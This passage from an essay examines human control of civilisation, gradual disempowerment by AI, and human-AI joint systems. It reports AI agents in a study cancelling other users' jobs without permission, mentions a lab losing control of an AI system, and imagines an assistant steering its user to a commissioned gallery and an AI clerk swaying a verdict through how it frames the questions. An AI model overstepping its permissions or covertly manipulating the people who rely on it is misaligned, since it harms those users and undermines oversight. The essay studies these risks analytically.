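The smallpox campaign fits the definition of control well. Governments set the goal in advance, smallpox would not have disappeared by itself, and the organisers changed their methods when the first ones fell short. It is less clear that people can do this reliably, since smallpox is still the only human disease they have eradicated. In 1955 the WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria, which it gave up in 1969. A campaign to eradicate polio by 2000 began in 1988 and still hasn't finished.

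Chin and colleagues give the ozone layer as their example of humanity noticing a problem, deciding what to do and doing it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments later agreed to phase out CFCs by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it bans. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

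The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which worked much like the 2-point penalty in the weapons example. The treaty also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. In 1987 many uses of CFCs had no good substitute, and chemical companies developed new ones faster because the treaty guaranteed them a market. This counts against an objection Barnett and colleagues could raise, that CFCs were easy to give up because substitutes existed.

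Drago tells a similar story about renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. Renewables produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, less than his figure of close to half, but early subsidies did help make solar power cheap.

### July 1914 and the climate

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Just over five weeks later, five of Europe's great powers were at war. A country that mobilised late risked defeat, so each mobilisation gave other governments a reason to mobilise. On 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany briefly believed that Britain and France might stay out, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. The Kaiser had the authority to give that order, but the army had only one plan, and Moltke answered that nobody could improvise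 the deployment of millions of men.

Historians disagree about how far anyone intended the First World War. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had sought it to gain power, while Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spread the responsibility among several governments that misjudged one another. Either way, hardly any of those leaders got what they wanted. Around nine million soldiers died, and the German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires had fallen by the end of 1922.

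Governments have also failed, more slowly, to control greenhouse emissions. In the 1992 climate convention, they set the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases at a safe level. Since then, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two thirds, and the gas's concentration in the air has risen from about 356 parts per million to more than 420. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but gets only a small share of the benefit, so the payoffs resemble those of the two rivals. Britain has still cut the emissions from its own territory by about half since 1990, partly because it now imports more of its goods. Its governments had some control over British emissions but very little over the climate, since Britain produces only about 1% of the world's emissions.

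People seem to steer their civilisation best when nobody gains much by refusing to cooperate, or when a treaty changes the incentives. Smallpox, for example, benefited no country. AI looks more like the harder cases, because companies and governments expect large rewards for being first. Chin and colleagues caution that the "AI race" may be more rhetoric than reality, and that rivals who believe in it may bring AI into decisions about war in response to an imagined threat.

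### Control at the scale of humanity

Chin and colleagues agree with much of the sceptical view. They write that humanity differs in kind from a company or a government, because it has no central authority or explicit objectives, and nobody designed how it responds to problems. Its goals emerge as billions of people argue, trade and imitate one another. They describe control at this scale as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future.

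Institutions sometimes set such goals openly, as the United Nations did with its Millennium Development Goals, but more often the process is slow. Chin and colleagues suggest that Christianity grew in third-century Rome partly because Christians cared for plague victims whom others left to die, and Romans could see that more people survived. They think slowness may help by giving people time to find out whether a new goal benefits them.

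Humanity has survived many mistakes partly because different societies made different ones. This protection weakens when everyone relies on the same few systems. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software. If thousands of businesses make decisions with similar models, they may all make the same mistake at once.

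The definition of control requires someone to set humanity's goals, but if those goals merely emerge, it is odd to say that humanity sets them. Chin and colleagues write that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history, which goes well beyond what their own description supports. A safer claim is that people sometimes notice where their society is heading and manage to change its direction. The more reliably they can do this, the more control they have over the future.

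Chin and colleagues' reply to people who deny human control altogether is more convincing. Control comes in degrees and levels, so people can lose some of it, as they do when they miss a train, and keep the rest. In August 1914 a French farmer could still decide what to plant, but not whether his country went to war. Chin and colleagues also care more about whether people can recover from a loss of control than about whether one ever happens.

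### A strong reading and a weak one

"Humans were never in control" can mean that no person or group has ever been able to steer a large outcome. If that were true, "loss of control" would be meaningless. The claim can also mean that people have steered some large outcomes, unevenly and with many failures. In that case, people have had partial control, which they can lose.

The eradication of smallpox and the protection of the ozone layer are enough to refute the strong reading. The argument for it is also incomplete, because even if humanity is not an agent, the WHO and the governments that signed the Montreal Protocol are. Competition and selection produce many large outcomes, but agents like these can sometimes change which behaviour competition rewards.

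These successes can count as control even if, as a sceptic could say, they were also products of incentives. Rich countries spent heavily on keeping smallpox out, so they had good reason to pay for its eradication. But a driver who stops at a red light also has good reason to stop, and she still controls the car. If having reasons ruled out control, nobody would control anything, and the sceptic's argument would no longer be about civilisation or AI in particular.

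Even if humans have never controlled their civilisation, they could still lose control of an AI system, as OpenAI did in July 2026. AI could also still make people's lives worse. Whether or not anyone was in control, institutions may have served people mainly because they needed them, and AI could reduce that need.

### Whose control it was

Most humans had no control over their civilisation even when some did. When Britain declared war in August 1914, it also committed India, whose 300 million people had no say. British women couldn't vote in parliamentary elections until 1918, and Swiss women couldn't vote in federal ones until 1971. Peter Lunenfeld, a professor of design at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Pew Research Center that humans have rarely or never been in charge of important decisions. He thinks existing power structures are more likely to control AI systems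 from the start than AI systems are to take control by themselves.

The successes involved coercion too. The smallpox campaign gave humanity control over a disease, but in its last years some health workers in South Asia took away people's control over their own bodies by breaking into their homes and vaccinating them by force.

How well a society can steer itself is a separate question from how many of its members take part. From 1980 to 2015 the Chinese government limited many couples to one child without giving them a say. Even this control was only partial. The average number of children per woman had already more than halved during the 1970s, before the policy began. Officials were also unable to make people want more children, though they had been able to stop them from having them. In 2016 the government let all couples have a second child, hoping for more births, but by 2024 the yearly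 number of births had nearly halved.

A process can seem to run itself even when a few people have a great deal of control over it. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the change persisted after they switched back. Lee describes Facebook and its users as coevolving, and one could say the same of X, although X's engineers, not its users, decide how the feed ranks posts. It therefore helps to ask who could change a system's settings before concluding that nobody controls it.

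The weak reading does show that past control is a poor ideal to restore. Keeping humans in control in the way they always have been would mean keeping arrangements that led to the First World War, let emissions rise for three decades after governments had promised to deal with them, and gave most people little or no say. But people who have controlled their civilisation badly can still lose something by having less control. The smallpox campaign succeeded because its organisers could see that their first method wasn't working and change it, and the Montreal Protocol succeeded because governments could tighten a treaty that had been too weak. People need to get better at this kind of correction, and many more of them need a part in it.

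## How people could lose influence without a takeover

A civilisation can serve people well even if nobody controls its direction, as long as its institutions depend on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could end that dependence. In their account, people lose influence because AI does their work better or more cheaply, and because shopkeepers, generals and ministers all have good reasons to use it.

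### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want. They call these systems "fairly aligned" with human preferences, which doesn't mean the systems are just. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because every large institution so far has depended on human work and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

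A company has to pay its workers, who spend their wages on things they want, so other companies have a reason to make those things. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Britain gave almost all men the vote in 1918, after millions of them had fought in the First World War. In August 1991, when Communist hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup soon collapsed.

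Cultures need people to pass them on, which limits how much harm a custom can do to those who follow it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly sceptical response, accepts this part of the argument. Cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but wouldn't have to once AI did the work.

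If AI takes over the work, people lose the influence that came from being needed. They keep their formal powers, but these may weaken too. A shopper without wages has few choices to make, and a member of parliament can't do much with a bill that only AI systems understand. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may follow harmful incentives more thoroughly than people do. A gambling company already earns more from addicts. An employee may refuse to send a bonus offer to a man who is losing his house, but an AI system set to raise revenue might send it.

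Losses in one domain can also speed up losses in the others. Money buys political influence, and governments write the rules of the economy. Culture shapes what people ask for, so a public used to AI friends, teachers and newsreaders may see no reason to keep jobs or public office for humans. Kulveit and colleagues think people might end up unable to command resources, affect outcomes, or perhaps even keep themselves alive.

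### From wages to taxes to politics

Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and income from capital, such as profits and rents, at 15%. AI then doubles the economy but takes over much of the work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 160 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 12 |
| Tax on capital | 6 | 24 |
| Total tax | 24 | 36 |

Before the change, three quarters of the government's tax revenue comes from wages (18 of 24). Afterwards only a third does (12 of 36), though the government has 50% more to spend. If every worker went on strike before the change, the government would lose at least 18, and probably more, since most businesses would have to close. Afterwards it would lose 12, and the machines would keep running. If the owners of capital moved abroad, the government would lose 24 after the change, compared with 6 before.

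A finance minister now has more reason to meet with the owners of AI systems and less reason to meet with workers. The owners ask for cheap electricity, lower taxes on data centres, and permission to use AI in jobs that the law reserves for people. Each concession makes it cheaper to replace workers. Wages then fall further, workers pay a smaller share of taxes, and the next minister has even less reason to meet with them.

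The "before" column is fairly realistic. Taxes on personal income and payrolls supply about 85% of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named the problem "the intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil revenue.

Governments could tax capital more heavily. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to do so. The tax could replace lost revenue from taxes on wages. But a government that relied on it would depend on AI companies instead of workers, which is the situation the paper warns about. To keep their influence, people would also need some control over how the government spends the money.

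### Comfortable people without a say

In the example, the change cuts workers' after-tax income from 42 to 28. If the government gives them 30 of its 36 in revenue, they have 58, over a third more than before the change. But their share of national income has dropped from 42% to 29%, and more than half of their income depends on the next budget.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may own more than ever while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably meet their own needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment can become absolute if the payments people rely on stop. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares policies across three stages, in which AI is only a tool, then fully automates some essential tasks, and finally all of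 them. By the last stage, few people could live on wages, so most would depend on what they owned or what the state gave them.

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes power over other people from the power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains the power to do a great deal, and nobody else has to lose power. So AI systems could far surpass human abilities without disempowering people. Anyone who expects people to lose power as AI gains it has to explain why. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation is that institutions would stop depending on people.

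Bales also distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Each could happen to the same family without a takeover:

- Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. A welfare office's AI system can stop the family's only income without giving a reason or allowing an appeal.
- Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life. The family can't afford a home, because data centres have driven up the price of land and electricity.
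- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. The family votes in every election, but each new government follows the same AI-written economic plan because nobody can work out an alternative.

The workers who live on 58 may be disenfranchised, but they aren't incapacitated. Whether they are dominated depends partly on whether the government could stop their payments at will. Bales mentions the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that having such power is enough for domination, even if nobody uses it. Bales writes mainly about AI systems that seize power, but notes that many systems with modest goals could together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without aiming to.

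### What the figures show so far

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step towards permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence. Handing tasks to AI, for instance, doesn't permanently disempower people if they can still take those tasks back. Most of the available figures concern the early steps, in which AI replaces workers and income moves from wages to capital.

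In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income. The share for the whole year may be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, 2026). The share should fall if the argument is right, but it was already falling before AI could do much office work. It was roughly 56% in 2000 and 52% in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Economists have blamed offshoring, weaker unions and the rise of a few very profitable companies, among other things. Kulveit and colleagues give a labour share of about 60%, but measures that include self-employed people's work are higher, so the two figures don't show a ten-point fall. Wages can also rise while their share falls, if the economy grows fast enough.

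Studies of young workers give mixed results. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026).

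The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the other two, since employers who cut back for any reason often stop hiring beginners first. But the American and French studies compare jobs that AI affects more with jobs it affects less, and both suggest that AI has replaced some young workers. None of the three studies measures influence. A programmer who uses AI to write all her code isn't necessarily disempowered, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, and an unemployed graduate can still vote.

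There is less evidence about culture. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for exchanges that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, although users rated the riskier conversations more highly. The study also describes how people could lose influence while they still have jobs. They will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work drifts away from what people value, the economy and culture could drift away from it too.

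### Whether governments neglect people they don't need

Oil states offer a partial test of whether governments give less attention to citizens whose taxes they don't need. *Token Taxes* claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't need them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens get free health care and education, and often a government job. But they can't vote their rulers out, so the two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment.

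Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods, some of them back to 1800, and found that they didn't generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

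Democracies also spend heavily on people whose work they don't need. More than a third of US federal spending goes to pensions and health care for people who are mostly retired. One could reply that workers support this spending because they expect to grow old, and that Norwegians still work and pay for most of what their government does. Neither case shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

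States have also neglected people they did need. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, and its economy would stop without them, but they can't vote in national elections. Until 2020 most of them couldn't change jobs without their employer's permission. The American South depended on enslaved workers but denied them political rights. Being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse to cooperate, and the vote can give them influence even when nobody needs their work. So the dependence argument is strongest where people have no other way to influence their government, and weakest in established democracies.

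### An AI representative for everyone

If AI weakens people's bargaining power, giving everyone a loyal AI agent to negotiate, invest and lobby for them might help to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such agents, but in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, one of them argues that this wouldn't be enough, because companies and governments would have agents too, and could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today might outwit its human lawyers, but a cheap AI model would have much less chance against one with vastly more computing power. A company's agents can also share everything they know and follow a single plan, which is harder for the agents of a million citizens who have each given different instructions.

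*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well agents coordinate when each serves a different person. It used five AI models and 77 simulated scenarios in which several people needed the same limited resource. In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Either one agent served all the researchers, or each had a separate agent.

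With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, measured by the value of the finished work. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. In larger groups, a smaller share of agents did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, that share fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

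Other agents booked trips and ordered meals for groups. In each scenario, one person made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent met the request about twice as often as a team did. The message containing the request almost always went to the agent that placed the order, but when it ordered, that agent had the message in view only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages. With this change, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the scenarios unchanged.

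Teams could do better than a single agent. In a simulated clinic, agents had to fit in urgent patients and rebook anyone displaced. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, while a single agent without those instructions succeeded 84.3% of the time.

The experiment bears on whether loyal agents would protect their users, because it shows that agents who each serve one person can leave the whole group worse off. It also shows that shared rules can often fix this. It doesn't test whether institutions stop serving people they no longer need, or what happens when one side has much better agents. The researchers also fixed the value of each job in advance. Citizens can't do that for each other, so somebody would have to decide whose requests a shared agent should put first. *Individual AI representatives* concludes that people need something like a state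 committed to empowering its citizens, but the state is one of the institutions that might stop serving them.

### Shares and votes

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people could live on capital after wages disappear, and that AI could help them invest. It says that convincing versions of the argument for gradual disempowerment either rely on badly aligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. The paper concedes a good deal by allowing the second possibility, because most people would still lose their control of the future.

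The richest tenth of American households already hold nearly nine tenths of the shares that households own. People without wages would also be more exposed to bad luck and bad government. If they lived on dividends and lost their savings, they couldn't earn more by working, and they would rely on the state to protect their property.

Formal ownership can also outlast real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, though the King has no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. But English kings lost that power through a civil war and a revolution, so their history doesn't show that powerful people lose control without noticing. Owners and politicians who want to keep their power would have good reason to watch what their AI systems do.

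Votes are a stronger objection because they don't depend on wages or savings. A politician who needs votes has to pay attention to voters wherever tax revenue comes from. But an election decides who governs only if the loser leaves and officials and soldiers obey the winner. So far officials and soldiers have been people, who could refuse an order to ignore the result. If AI did their jobs, the outcome would depend on whom the AI obeyed. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving people shares of computing power to replace the leverage they lose as workers. But the shares would give people leverage only if they could withhold the computing power and no government could take the shares back.

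### Whether people would notice in time

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks accounts of a gradual loss of influence leave out politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe how losses lead to further losses, but say little about people who get angry and organise. He makes the same criticism of Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 scenario, in which surveillance, manipulation, economic disruption and other harms from AI gradually accumulate until society collapses. He expects fear of advanced AI to provoke conflict that could redirect its development, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist. He also doubts that every country would follow the same path, since European welfare states may cushion job losses better and the Chinese government can control how companies use AI.

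Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. The Luddites failed after Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The farm workers did better; the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines didn't return on the old scale. In 2023 Hollywood writers struck for nearly five months and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers, many of them skilled professionals, may be better placed to organise than earlier ones were.

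Whether losses keep growing or level off depends on how strongly each one causes the next. Suppose that whenever people lose 1% of their economic influence, they also lose 0.5% of their political influence, and vice versa. An economic loss of 1% then leads to a further economic loss of 0.25%, then about 0.06%, and the total settles at about 1.33%. If every 1% loss caused another full 1%, the losses would keep mounting until people had no influence left. If losing wages made people organise and vote, they might win back part of what they had lost. Nobody has measured these effects, so the claim that losses in one domain speed up losses in others remains untested. Even for military AI alone, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that would define gradual disempowerment clearly. It warns that people might not detect small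 losses of control until they had given up their authority.

People's ability to resist also depends on leverage they could lose. The writers' strike worked because the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-equipped security forces could hold off a revolution, and those forces might obey orders like the ones the Soviet unit refused in 1991. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the people in power. He also thinks society could follow the gradual path for years before unrest suddenly broke out, and by then protesters might have much less leverage.

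## What makes humans and machines one system

Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence to AI, but after a merger the two may be hard to tell apart. People and AI systems form a joint system when neither part alone can explain their combined behaviour, as in the ministry whose officials and AI agents learned from each other. Cohesion is how far the parts of a joint system depend on one another and act towards shared goals. The word covers three properties that often occur together but don't have to:

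- Mutual dependence: each part does worse without the others, or can't function at all.
- Shared goals: the parts favour the same outcomes, so one part rarely gains by harming another.
- Acting as a unit: the whole behaves like a single agent, and treating it as one helps to predict what it will do.

Humans and machines can depend on each other unequally. Suppose the ministry's officials and agents together produce 100 usable drafts a week. Alone, the officials would produce 10 and the agents 95. Both sides would lose something if they were separated, but the officials would lose far more.

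The three properties also occur in nature. Cells and insects have no plans, so their "goals" are outcomes that natural selection has shaped their behaviour to produce.

| | Mutual dependence | Shared goals | Acts as a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf-cutter ant colony | Yes | Almost entirely | Yes |
| Cell and its mitochondria | Yes | Almost entirely | Yes |
| World tin market | Yes | No | No |
| Prison | Partly | No | Yes |
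| Cricket with a hairworm | One way only | No | Yes, near the end |

Cohesion can look like a single thing in a leaf-cutter ant colony or an animal cell. The ant queen lays the eggs while her workers grow the fungus that feeds the colony, and neither can keep the colony going alone. Mitochondria, which supply most of an animal cell's energy, can no longer live independently as their bacterial ancestors did.

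The other three cases each have some of the properties but not all of them. Tin miners and manufacturers need each other, but each wants a better price at the other's expense, and the market as a whole has no goal. A prison counts, feeds and locks up its inmates on a fixed schedule. Many prisons also rely on inmates to cook and clean, so they run smoothly with the help of people who would leave at once if they could. A hairworm grows inside a cricket and then changes the cricket's behaviour so that it jumps into water. The two move as one animal during the jump, but only the worm benefits, because it swims out to breed while the cricket often drowns.

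West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, find that dependence and agreement can also occur separately among social insects. Some aphid colonies have soldiers and almost no internal conflict, but the aphids that breed could still breed without the soldiers. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, queens and workers depend on each other but have conflicting interests. Far more larvae develop into queens than the colony can use, and the workers kill the surplus. Someone who predicts that people and AI will become one may be predicting dependence, agreement or unity, and evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others.

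### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known argument that a person and a tool can form one thinking system. Its first example is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in one's head takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to move it into place. If the same process happened inside the head, people would call it thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to call it something else when part of it happens on a screen.

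Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed the museum was there before she recalled the address, and they think Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook.

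"The Extended Mind" rejects the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, because this adds a step that explains nothing. It would be just as odd to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. The paper also describes a physically identical twin of Otto whose notebook wrongly gives the address as 51st Street. The twin walks to a different street, so the two men's beliefs must differ because of what is in their notebooks.

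The notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because of four features:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that the last feature is necessary, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception. A guidebook consulted once wouldn't qualify, and in 1998 they thought the internet would lack several of the features for most people. But another person could qualify. One partner in an unusually interdependent couple might store some of the other's beliefs, and a secretary or an accountant might store some of an employer's or client's.

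### Being connected and being a part

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to assume that whatever interacts closely with a mind must be part of it. They open with a mock example in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is "coupled to the mathematician". A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is closely connected to the muscle but isn't part of it. In the same way, Otto can rely on his notebook without the notebook being part of his memory.

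Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of a mind depends on the kind of process that goes on inside it. In their view, mental processes must involve representations whose meaning doesn't come from a convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean something only because English speakers use them that way, whereas the states of his brain have meaning without any such agreement. They also argue that brains process information differently from tools, which is why a brain, unlike a DVD player, can use language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive a car. They regard this difference as a fact about present tools, not a necessary truth.

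Clark answers in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* that no single neuron thinks either, yet neurons are parts of a system that does. A notebook can likewise be part of a thinking system without thinking itself, so the question is whether it is part of one. Clark also responds to the objection that the writing in a notebook has only conventional meaning. He imagines Martians who store exact images of pages they have seen and read them later. Those images contain only conventional writing, but we would surely count them as part of the Martians' memory.

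This reply answers the pencil objection, but Clark still has to distinguish the parts of a mind from things that a mind merely uses, and for that he relies on the conditions about trust and availability. The argument from what tools can't do is weaker now that AI systems use language, recognise faces and drive cars. The systems may still do these things differently from brains, so Adams and Aizawa could keep their conclusion, but they would need better evidence for it.

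### An AI with goals of its own

In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Clark says outside information counts as part of a person's extended mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. He expects people to get used to this as they come to rely on "more personalized A.I." According to New Scientist, he considers such extension neither good nor bad in itself. But he worries that people who extend their minds with generative AI will be vulnerable if a power cut or cyberattack takes it away.

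People notice when a service stops working, but they may not notice when only its contents change. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, and left the question open. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out lists of words to help remember them. When the researchers secretly added a word, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along.

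Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with an AI assistant whose developer earns a commission from a private gallery. When he asks for the museum's address, the assistant gives him the gallery's instead. Otto consults the assistant constantly, gets its answers immediately and believes them, so the assistant meets every condition except past endorsement.

Requiring past endorsement would exclude the gallery's address, but it would also exclude most of what people want from generative AI, which is useful because it produces sentences and plans they haven't seen before. If the condition were relaxed so that Otto only had to have endorsed the assistant as a source, the gallery's address would count as his belief again. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins its title phrase for AI that contributes while a person is writing or drawing. The risks it considers include a loss of authenticity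 and an imbalance of generative power.

Clark and Chalmers' conditions for being part of someone's mind cover dependence and trust but not shared goals. An AI with goals of its own can therefore meet them, at least if one relaxes or drops the condition of past endorsement. An accountant who embezzles from a trusting client could meet the same conditions. Adding a rule that every part of a mind must serve its owner would exclude too much, because an addict's cravings are surely part of the addict's mind. It seems better to accept that part of a person's mind can work against that person.

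Clark and Chalmers conclude that if the mind extends into the world, interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Sending Otto to the gallery would then be more like tampering with his memory than like showing him an advertisement.

### Groups with views of their own

Most joint systems will include more than one person, so it matters how people form a single agent, even without AI. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on *Group Agency*, his 2011 book with the philosopher Philip Pettit. On his account, an agent has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. A group agent is an organised collective, such as a company, a court or a state, that meets these conditions as a whole. Workers on strike act together, but List counts each of them as a separate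 agent. The members of a group agent don't have to share all their goals, and can disagree bitterly about what the group should do.

List argues that group agents are real. If social scientists can't explain a company's behaviour without treating it as an agent, he says, they have a provisional reason to think it is one. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton thought instead that when we say a group believes something, we mean only that all or most of its members do.

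*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes a problem called the discursive dilemma. In his example, three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay damages. By law, the defendant is liable only if he caused the harm and had a duty of care towards the victim.

| | Did he cause the harm? | Did he have a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
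| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge's views are consistent, the majority views are inconsistent when taken together. Most of the judges think the defendant caused the harm and most think he had a duty of care, but most reject the conclusion that follows, which is that he is liable. If the court votes only on liability, it finds him not liable. If it votes on the premises and then applies the law, it finds him liable, though two of its three judges think he isn't. In the second case, "the court believes he is liable" can't be shorthand for what most of the judges believe.

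The dilemma needn't be rare. Each judge can answer the two premises in four ways, so three judges can produce 64 patterns of answers (4 × 4 × 4). The dilemma arises in the six patterns where one judge accepts both premises, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. If all patterns were equally likely, the dilemma would arise in about 9% of cases, and in a very large court the share would approach 25%. Real judges don't vote at random, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

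With more premises, a group can adopt a view that none of its members holds. Pettit imagines three people who own the company they work for and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the equipment would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. But each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the purchase. If the group decides by voting on each premise, it will still give up the pay rise and buy the equipment.

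A better voting system won't solve the problem in general. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) discuss their proof that no procedure can meet a few minimal conditions, such as counting every member equally, and always produce consistent group judgments. Groups therefore have to choose between following their members on every question and being consistent.

Pettit thinks groups with a purpose will usually choose to be consistent. He imagines a political party that rules out tax rises in March and promises more defence spending in June. If its members then vote in September to spend more on everything else, people will ridicule the party. To be taken seriously, it must often let its past decisions settle new ones, even if most of its members now disagree with the result.

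### An AI member

Now suppose that judge C is an AI system and the two human judges vote as before. If the court votes on the premises, it finds the defendant liable, even though both humans reject that verdict and only the AI accepts it.

The AI had only one vote in three, and neither premise would have passed without a human's support, so the AI did not decide the case alone, even though it looks as if it did. If judge A had denied that the defendant caused the harm, or judge B had denied the duty of care, the court would not have found the defendant liable. If the AI had been judge A instead, the court would have reached the same verdict, and the AI would have disagreed with it. The verdict is the court's view in the sense that it follows from all the votes and the court's procedure. It matches the AI's view only because the AI happened to accept both premises.

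An AI system that chose the procedure would have more power than one that voted. The same votes free the defendant or make him liable, depending on which question the court votes on, so an AI clerk without a vote could settle the case by drafting the questions. In a ministry, an AI system that keeps the record of past decisions could tell officials which new policy those decisions require. Every official might dislike the policy but accept that the ministry was committed to it.

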